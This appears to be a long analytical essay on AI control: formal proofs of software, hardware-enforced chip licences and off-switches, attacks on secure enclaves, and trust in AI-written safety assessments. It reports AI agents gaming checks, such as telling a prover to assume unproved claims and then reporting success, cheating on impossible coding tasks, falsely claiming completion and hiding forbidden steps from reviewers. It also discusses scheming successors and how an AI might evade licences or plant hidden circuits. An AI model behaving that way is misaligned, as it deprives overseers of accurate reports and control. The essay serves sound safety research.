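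For some of these, the checker can question the prover instead of reading a full proof. Suppose a wine taster says two wines are different, but they taste the same to the waiter. The waiter pours one at random, out of the taster's sight, and asks which it is. They repeat this 20 times. A taster who is bluffing has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly every time. If the taster does so, the waiter can be almost certain that the wines differ without learning to taste the difference.

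Mathematicians call such an exchange an interactive proof. In 1990, Adi Shamir showed that a checker with modest computing power and a source of random numbers can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve in a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is working out who wins many board games under perfect play. The guarantee holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, so a superintelligence could not persuade the checker to accept a wrong answer. But it fails if the prover can predict the checker's random choices, just as the taster could cheat by watching the waiter pour. Debate between AI systems borrows from this theory but replaces the exact final check with a human judge's opinion.

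### What AI systems can prove so far

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported how often AI systems could write a program and prove it correct. The figures, from the study by Bursuc and colleagues, count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, usually within five attempts. The best single model did less well:

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
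|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

Tegmark also said that success at the easier task of proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The first figure is for one model, but the second is the combined score of nine models, the best of which reached 89% by itself. A rise from 68% to 89% is still fast progress, though most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

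The AI systems succeeded most often with Dafny and Verus, not with the 300-line checker, and these two tools pass much of the reasoning to automated solvers, which are large programs that people also have to trust. Lean checks finished proofs with a much smaller core program, but the AI systems did worst there. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that in roughly a quarter of them, the AI had proved something other than what people originally wanted. About 9% of the sample had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had badly translated ones.

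By mid-2026, AI systems could do this for some whole software projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 43 projects adapted from real software, with 90 minutes for each. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting, wrote and fully proved 27 of them. It met 87% of the individual requirements across all the projects, but a single unproved requirement can hide a serious bug. Ten projects were not completed by any system tested, though later models may do better.

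In the finished projects, most of the proof text consisted of intermediate results, and the agents reused many of these for several requirements. If libraries of such results carry over from one project to the next, each proof could reduce the work needed for later ones, which would help make control easier over time. However, Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an efficient method with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. A company in a close race might prefer the faster program and go without the proof.

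In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to build software that people might rely on for security, including encryption and a messaging program. The software is about 78,000 lines long, and an automated prover confirmed 49,280 separate claims about it. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. He treats this single comparison as illustrative. For most of the code, the proofs show that the program will not crash or read outside its own memory, but not that it computes the right answer.

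Mathematics offers a larger test of what happens when AI produces more than people can read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and claimed that they solved hundreds of open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that many of the results had no independent verification, and that experts can need months or years to review a major one. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. For these, mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims. For the rest, they have to follow the argument themselves,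 and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI has said some of these could contain errors.

### What a proof takes for granted

The best-known program proved correct is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. In 2009, seL4's developers published a machine-checked proof that its source code meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. The original proof assumed that the compiler translated the code correctly, that the processor worked as its makers described, and that the start-up code left the machine in the right state. If the start-up code set up the memory wrongly, the proof would not apply to the running system.

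Researchers later removed the compiler from the list for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches its source code. A trusted base can therefore shrink over time. The proof also stays valid against a cleverer attacker, though that attacker may be better at finding what the proof left out.

Philipp's agents left out several requirements. SSH, a standard for secure remote connections, requires each program to derive its encryption keys by combining certain values in a fixed order. An agent swapped two of these values, and the prover accepted the program because nobody had written a requirement about the order. The first stages of a connection worked, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with OpenSSH, which other people had written. This was an honest mistake, but a dishonest builder would look for an error that did not show up when the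 program connected to other people's software.

Timing was another gap. It can leak secrets even from a program that meets its specification, so Philipp had to measure it separately. His compiler had not been proved correct either.

The agents also tried to get round the prover. When one of them could not prove some claims, it added instructions telling the prover to assume that they were true, and then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this, but the agents then began excluding parts of the code from proof. He could not ban that too, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. He relied on human review to tell necessary exclusions from unnecessary ones. Tegmark and Omohundro require that the AI not write the checker, but people also have to control which assumptions the checker accepts and which code it examines.

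### Writing down what people want

The most common objection to the proposal is that nobody can specify "does not harm people". Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept this, and suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state. They say it is quite easy, for example, to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They would first protect nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

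A provably secure login would be a real improvement, but an attacker could still persuade an employee to reveal a password, and the system would then admit the attacker exactly as specified. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AI systems to manipulate, bribe and blackmail people. To rule out such attacks, the specification would have to cover how the employee came to share the password, which is much harder to define.

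The same problem is worse for the DNA synthesiser. A machine can easily check an order against a list of known dangerous sequences, but a new virus would not be on the list. To prove that an unknown sequence is harmless, someone would need an exact theory of what it does in a human body. If the machine rejected every order that lacked such a proof, it would probably reject nearly all useful orders too.

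AI can help people find mistakes in specifications, and proofs can make some of that help safe to accept. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a requirement was impossible to meet, or that several requirements contradicted each other. This exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, and the proof checker could confirm them whatever the agents' motives. But no proof can show that a consistent specification is what people meant, so if an AI proposes the wording, people still have to judge its advice.

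Philipp suggests that standards organisations should also publish their technical standards as formal specifications. This would have caught the mistake in the SSH program, and many independent experts could examine one shared specification. The approach works best where people have already agreed on exact rules, as they have for encryption.

### Proofs about the physical world

Even a good specification refers to a mathematical model, which may not match the world. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that "provably safe" AI is feasible. He points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

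This problem is less serious for most software, because new discoveries about gravity are unlikely to affect whether a program adds correctly. It is more serious when a specification is about people, living things or a device that somebody may attack. Proposals known as guaranteed safe AI therefore require three separate parts: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes in that model are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The verifier might establish only that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below some limit. Any such guarantee is only as good as the model, and an AI that supplied the model could leave out the process it meant to exploit.

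Tegmark and Omohundro answer that anything less than proof is worse. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find it. The logic is correct within a model, but this does not mean that people can rely only on what they can prove. An attacker can in principle break an ordinary cipher by trying every key, so nobody can prove that the key is impossible to find. People use ciphers anyway because the search would take far too long. Philipp's proofs show that his software carries out a few encryption methods as described, including the widely used cipher AES, but the strength of those methods remains an assumption.

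### Programs instead of neural networks

The most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Nobody knows how to prove much about what such a network will do. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this problem by using networks to discover useful methods, then having AI rewrite those methods as ordinary programs that are easier to prove correct.

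In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described how he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, the same task as in the example above. An automated tool then converted the network's method into Python code, which they proved correct in Dafny for all numbers. Tegmark called it a toy example. A short, exact method for addition was already known, but it is unclear whether one exists for recognising a face or judging whether a person is lying.

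Tegmark has since conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. He observes that people can write down a modest part of what they know, while cats can't write down any. If he is right, this kind of control would become easier as AI became more capable. But he offers no measurements, and he and Omohundro concede that turning knowledge into code might require human-level AI, which some researchers think would be too late.

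Omohundro now emphasizes securing everything an AI could use to do damage, including software, chips and laboratories. An untrusted AI could still design machines or propose actions, as long as it proved that they stayed within set limits. This approach doesn't require proving anything about the AI's neural network, and it makes the AI's motives matter less.

The protection also has to be nearly complete, because an AI that could not get past a proved system might use an unproved one or secretly build its own equipment. Omohundro accepts that a hidden AI could be a huge problem, and expects the greatest risk to come before the proved infrastructure is in place. Securing part of the infrastructure would still be useful if it protected the most dangerous equipment. But most of the proving would have to happen while AI systems were capable enough to do it and the world was still mostly unprotected.

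### Proofs about all future behaviour

Some researchers try to prove things about the AI itself. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority, from deferring to people first to getting its task done last. Nayebi proves that the agent will wait for human approval and leave its off switch alone, and that the chance of a violation stays small if it has learned these goals almost correctly. Any agents it creates must inherit the same goals. The result applies to a mathematical game between an agent and an overseer, and nobody has yet shown how to train a language model to fit it.

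Nayebi then asks what people can verify if an attacker has altered the agent. He proves that no general method can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that obeys people while running the program in the background, then disables its off switch if the program finishes. A method that could always tell whether an agent will ever disobey could therefore also tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

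Like the related theorem that Gumbau Mezquita applied to self-modifying programs, this result concerns all possible agents. People could still insist on agents of a kind they know how to verify. They can also ask the easier question of whether an agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that if the number is not too large, a computer can answer this efficiently with a small chance of error.

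The developer can even prove the answer to an outsider without revealing how the agent works. This might help with Carlsmith's concern that a treaty would require each country to let a rival's inspectors examine its most valuable secrets. But the proof requires an exact description of the agent's surroundings, and no country has one for an AI working in the real world.

A dishonest agent can also wait for the time limit to pass. If people have verified its behaviour for only a million steps, it can misbehave on the next one. To prevent this, they would have to stop it and verify it again before each limit, for as long as they used it. That could preserve control, but the task would get easier only if the work needed for each check fell faster than the agents grew more complex.

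## Can hardware hold its limits against a more capable system?

A proof about a program holds only if the processor works as its makers described. Anyone who can alter the chip can bypass the limits in its software, even proven ones. But if the chip itself enforces a limit, that limit binds every program that runs on it, including one written by a superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro want "provably compliant hardware", whose limits software could no more break than the laws of physics. AI developers need thousands of specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers, so only a few companies would have to build in such limits.

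### How a chip could enforce a limit

Many chips already use signed firmware. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the chip runs only versions with a valid signature. A counter that can only go up stops the owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, infers from Nvidia's documents that its H100 chip has both the signature check and the counter. But the signature check can be faulty. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk records that in 2025 Google found a fault in the check on AMD processors that let attackers load malicious code.

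Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant inspector what it is running. The chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the software and data it has loaded, and the inspector compares the record with what the owner declared. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that attestation makes a record hard to fake but does not stop a developer from running something else.

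Expiring licences limit what a chip's owner can run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes them as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much, it stops or slows down until the owner gets another licence. Tegmark and Omohundro compare a similar scheme to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical to survive, so they die if they escape the laboratory.

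All these mechanisms can fail if someone opens the chip and rewires it or extracts its keys. To prevent this, engineers can seal the chip in an enclosure with sensors, such as a conducting mesh in the walls whose electrical properties change when it is cut. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys. It can also destroy the chip, for example by applying too high a voltage. The enclosure must let out the chip's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for a modern AI chip.

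Petrie, Aarne and colleagues combine these mechanisms in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. Governments could agree on rules for this processor to apply, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. The chip would stop working unless its owner regularly installed an approved update, perhaps every three months. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a stricter rule, under which the chip would run only programs accompanied by a proof that they meet its specification.

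### A weekly licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that would need a new licence at regular intervals, such as every week, from a person who controls the signing key. The design exists only on paper. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit would control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. To renew its licence, a circuit would generate a random number, the key holder's system would sign it, and the circuit would check the signature. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the rest of the chip.

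This would stop several attacks:

- Thieves could not use stolen chips, because the allowance drops to zero when a chip loses power.
- Owners could not reuse a licence or copy it to another chip, because it works only for one random number.
- An AI running on the chips could not give itself more time by rewriting their software, and there would be no secret key on the chip for it to steal.

The chips need a new licence to keep running, so people could also shut the data centre down by not issuing one. That would work even if an AI had cut the building's connection to the outside world.

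However, an AI could do a lot of harm in a week, or copy itself to chips elsewhere that don't need a licence. A licence could also last longer than a week, because the chips measure it in work done rather than days. The example licence in Petrie's earlier firmware design allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running constantly at 1.7 billion cycles a second, but nearly two weeks on one that was idle half the time. Shorter licences would reduce the danger, but a brief network failure could then shut down the whole data centre.

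The chips also cannot detect how people will use the output. If an AI searches for flaws in a bank's software, the computation may look the same whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Other attacks would target the licensing system. Someone could steal the signing key, or deceive or blackmail the person who controls it. Requiring several people to approve each licence would make this harder, though how much harder would depend on who they are. An AI that learned to forge signatures could unlock every chip that relied on them, so Petrie suggests that some of the circuits use different forms of cryptography, or none.

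Human control over the licences would also be indirect. With 1,000 security circuits on each chip, the data centre would need 10 million signatures a week. A person could approve the batch, but a computer would have to sign it, and that computer would have to be trusted too. The person would also need a reason to approve, and if the only evidence were a weekly safety report written by the AI on the chips, the licence would be only as trustworthy as that report.

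### What attackers have already broken

Most public evidence about robustness comes from secure enclaves, the protected areas of commercial processors that keep data secret and support attestation. Researchers published three physical attacks on them within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. The last, TEE.fail, defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attack took about three minutes and required physical access to the server and control of the core of its operating system. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

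The attack could extract attestation keys, including some that SecurityWeek says an attacker could use to compromise Nvidia's protections. A data centre's owner with such a key could send an inspector a false record of what the chips were running.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but all three companies exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to withstand, according to Wombatech (2025). Schneier on Security objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. This objection is hard to answer for AI licences, because the data centre's owner has physical access and is one of the people the licence is meant to restrain.

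Other hardware has held up better. Petrie and Aarne report that four security devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, have the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard and that nobody has publicly broken them, though an older IBM device was broken. They still think national governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about AI chips themselves, describing the security features of the current and next generations as unlikely to be robust. One reason is that most chipmakers do not appear to invite leading outside experts to attack their designs.

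Nobody has tested any of this hardware against a superintelligence. Petrie mainly considers an opponent with about a billion dollars and a secret project, and treats a national government as a more ambitious case. An AI would need people or robots to open an enclosure, which is a real obstacle, but it might find an easier attack that people had missed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chips do not need to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspections rely on the same principle. Detection could deter a government that fears being caught, but it would be much less useful against an AI that could take control before the next inspection. Stopping that AI would require an enclosure that disabled the chip as soon as tampering began.

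### Tracking chips today

Nvidia has begun to require some customers to track their chips, and the United States Congress is considering a similar rule, but both are much simpler than a weekly licence. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install to report where their chips are and how they are working. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch the chips off, a choice meant to calm fears of a hidden kill switch. It supports attestation on the two newest generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

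The software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties. Nvidia also cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it, because customers can rent it from another country.

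In March 2026, a US House committee voted 42–0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that did not require location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include a stricter version in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. This version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

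These measures are meant to keep chips out of China, not to control AI systems. They could still make licensing easier later, since a regulator would first need to know which chips exist and where they are. Petrie and colleagues expect export controls to create some of the early demand for their technology.

### Whether hardware control gets easier

Each generation of chips can correct weaknesses found in the last, and companies replace their chips quickly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding their mechanism to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. That would be too slow if superintelligence arrived in two or three years, as Irving thinks possible. A licence added through firmware would be faster but more vulnerable to physical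 attack. In 2024, Petrie thought it could reach already-sold chips within a year.

The estimate also depends on computing power continuing to grow rapidly. If governments slowed AI development by limiting the production of new chips, old chips would stay useful for longer. This could delay the replacement of insecure hardware, unless manufacturers kept making secure chips and owners had to trade in their old ones.

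Old chips can also become more dangerous as algorithms improve. At the rate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance would halve six times in four years. After those four years, a set of unlicensed chips could do work that would take 64 times as many of the same chips today. The unlicensed chips might be useless for building the most advanced systems but still powerful enough to build a dangerous one.

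Attackers improve too. The two attacks before TEE.fail worked only on servers with an older type of memory, so newer hardware offered some protection until TEE.fail broke it about a month later. Companies can often repair software with an update, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a flaw in a chip's security hardware could mean replacing millions of chips.

Governments could also abandon the system. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any country able to make AI chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the mechanism. Ansari thinks a few manufacturers' dominance of the industry is already ending. If more countries learn to make advanced chips, this kind of control will be harder to maintain, even if licensed chips keep getting more secure.

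### Hidden circuits

AI could help engineers design more secure chips, but it could also hide a circuit in them that disables the security. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which human researchers added a tiny component to a chip. Repeatedly running a rare instruction gradually charged the component until it let an attacker in. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a circuit, because testers would have to happen to run the right instruction enough times.

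Inspectors can look for hidden circuits by taking apart randomly chosen finished chips and comparing images of them with the published design. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 chips and someone alters 1,000 of them. If inspectors examine 300, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If only ten are altered, the chance is about 3%. Sampling is therefore better at catching someone who needs thousands of altered chips than someone who needs a few. It also works only if the inspectors recognise the alteration when they see it.

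Petrie and Aarne suggest two other methods for the guarantee processor. The first is to use chips whose circuits people configure after manufacture, which makes it harder for a factory to know where to put a hidden circuit. The second is to buy processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. This protects against one dishonest manufacturer, but not against a flaw in a design that all three copied.

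None of these methods is enough if an AI has hidden the flaw in the published design. Every chip would then match the design, just as a compiler can match its source code when that code contains a disguised flaw. To find the flaw, people would have to understand the design itself, and they are unlikely to manage that for a chip with 80 billion transistors.

Even if an AI designed the AI chip, people might be able to design and inspect a much smaller processor that guards it. In one version of the plan by Petrie and Aarne, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this "guarantee processor", so people have less need to trust the chip's inner workings. But the processor also needs software to decide which computations to allow. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write the more sophisticated checks, with other AI systems spending at least as much computing power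 on scrutinising them. People could then inspect the processor's circuits, but they would still depend on AI to judge whether its rules were sound.

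## Can safety evidence produced by AI be believed?

Judging whether a guard chip's rules are sound is a small version of deciding whether the next AI system is safe to run, which people must do at every stage of bootstrapping. No proof can settle whether a system is safe, because nobody can write an exact specification of a safe AI. People have to weigh test results, experiments and arguments instead, and under most plans AI systems will have produced much of this evidence.

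Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such evidence could convince careful people and still be badly wrong, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. The four authors, who include Irving, wrote the paper at the UK AI Security Institute. They analyse a scheme in which each AI helps to assess its successor:

1. Developers build Agent 0 and confirm that it is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
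2. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to align Agent 1. They combine their results into a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming.
3. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2.
4. The process repeats, so that Agent N helps to assess Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

People do less of the work in each round. At first they choose the research questions and write the assessments. Later the agents do most of this, and people review the results much as a funder reviews the research it pays for.

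Bowkis and colleagues worry that the scheme could fail without developers noticing, because the assessed risk is low but the next agent is dangerous. They set aside the possibility that an agent sabotages the research, because that requires scheming, and the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because developers would at least know they had no solution.

### Tasks that people grade badly

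Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. AI can also be trained on tasks without clear criteria if people can judge the results reliably. Nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can reliably say whether a photograph shows one, so they can train an AI to do the same. Problems arise when a task lacks clear criteria and human judgement of it is also systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely and wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An AI trained to win their approval would have learned to write persuasive papers about the aether.

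A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind. The first is judging what indirect evidence shows. Developers cannot safely give a possibly dangerous AI a chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as how honestly it answers test questions or how a weaker model responds to the same training, and must judge how much these reveal. The second is combining many uncertain results into one estimate, even though the results may all be wrong for the same reason.

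Work that looks routine can require similar judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to invent, and how to interpret what the model does.

### Why reviewers might miss more

Human researchers get these things wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find.

If people train an AI by rewarding work that looks right to them, it stops making the mistakes they notice and keeps making the others. Some of its mistakes will also be unlike human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put "scheming test" in the name of a file that the tested model can see, which would reveal the test's purpose.

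AI research is also more uniform than human research, because copies of an agent share their training and therefore many of their blind spots. Agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and connections between errors are harder to trace across a thousand papers than across ten. Finally, the case for trusting a superintelligence might rest on ideas that no human can follow, in which case human reviewers could not find the mistakes in it.

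Reviewers also lack some of the material they would need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate research. The developers of 83% of them had released the code, but only 38% had released the logs or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

The five reasons are mostly predictions, but Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests by AI companies. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The tests show that AI systems produce misleading work, but the figures include only the cases that someone caught, so they cannot measure how much reviewers miss.

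### Ten papers and one assumption

The overall assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Their example has no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose people start with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds that the agent is safe. If the papers are independent, ten of them raise the odds of safety to 1,024 to 1, which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.1%.

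Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is false, the papers are no evidence either way. In that case the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance is

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 50%) ≈ 5%

if the papers' results leave the 10% unchanged. That is about 50 times the first figure, although none of the papers has misreported its results.

More papers of the same kind would barely help, since even a hundred could not bring the risk below 5%. But if a different sort of study cut the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would leave a risk of only about 0.6%. So testing the shared assumption is much more useful than adding papers that rely on it, though people can test it only if they have noticed it.

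An assumption can also hold for one agent but not the next. For example, some results about training hold only if the model cannot deliberately influence its own training. If Agent N+1 is the first model that can, all those results fail together. To make shared assumptions easier to trace, people could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but they would then have to trust its choice.

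A developer who treated the papers as independent would lower their risk estimate with every new paper and might conclude that control was getting easier, although a correct estimate would have stayed near 5%.

### Whether developers can learn from their mistakes

In most sciences, an error that survives one experiment eventually shows up in another. For example, physicists gave up the idea of the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot count on this kind of correction. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a misaligned AI, and they could discover the error only when the AI causes a catastrophe.

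Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes a more hopeful case for trial and error, at least for AI with roughly the abilities of a human expert. Developers would set up about half a dozen largely independent ways to catch misalignment, such as examining a model's internal workings, trying to provoke misalignment in tests, and monitoring the model after release. When one check gave a warning, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. No single check would be reliable, but the essay argues that a model at this level could not evade all of them at once.

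Anthropic acknowledges that every new attempt under this plan slightly favours models that can get past the checks. With a full set of excellent checks, developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, but with only two or three, a handful of attempts could produce a dangerous model that passes. The method would also start to fail once AI systems became much better than people at reasoning about safety. Anthropic hopes that human-level AI researchers will have found better methods by then. So even if the bumpers produced a trustworthy Agent 0, people would still have to judge its research on Agent 1.

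### Fixing ten known faults

AI agents can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

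Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further, hidden benchmark showed whether the improvement carried over. Another AI inspected their code for cheating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

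The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on the hidden benchmark, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

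Chen and colleagues do not present this as a fair comparison. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might also have done better. The benchmarks are only substitutes for behaviour in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

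Chen and colleagues chose the ten tasks partly because all of them had clear scores, citing Bowkis and colleagues' warning about work that people judge badly. The results therefore show that AI can do the measurable part of alignment research, which Bowkis and colleagues do not dispute. People still had to decide which faults to measure and which benchmarks to trust. Those decisions mattered because when the agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others.

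The same was true of an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, but humans had invented the measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent such measures themselves one day. A flaw in one of those measures would then affect all the research that used it.

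Chen and colleagues also ran a test that looks more like Agent N working on Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But a safety assessment would also have to establish how dangerous a model with a score of 65% is, which the audit could not do.

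Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of it involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, though some agents tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from detected cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

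### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that no benchmark could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work and a $3,000 budget for AI use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

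The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but judged poorly what the experiments meant. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no signal from inside the model could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". An agent writing a safety assessment could make the same mistake if it ran a few tests for scheming, found none, and concluded that the model was not scheming.

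Each agent could also send its drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them as minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, though it was more lenient than the humans. The research was bad, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make the papers look better.

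This supports the claim that AI judgement is weak where there is no score to improve. It is weaker evidence that people will fail to notice the faults, since the experts saw them clearly. However, the experts had spent months on the same questions, and nobody will have that advantage when assessing a new kind of AI. The experiment was also very small. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and some members of the research team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team saw many of the same failures when it repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol.

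### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism in 2025. He proposed beginning with experimental research, partly to develop better ways of evaluating the rest.

Researchers could, for example, take a question whose answer they know, have one AI argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and see which forms of debate lead a judge who doesn't know the answer to the truth. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them. AI labour would let them run a very large number of these experiments.

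People can also evaluate the author instead of the work. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may trust it because the professors who wrote it are reputable. Developers might gain similar grounds for trusting an AI by studying how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones, or by using tools that reveal what it is trying to do.

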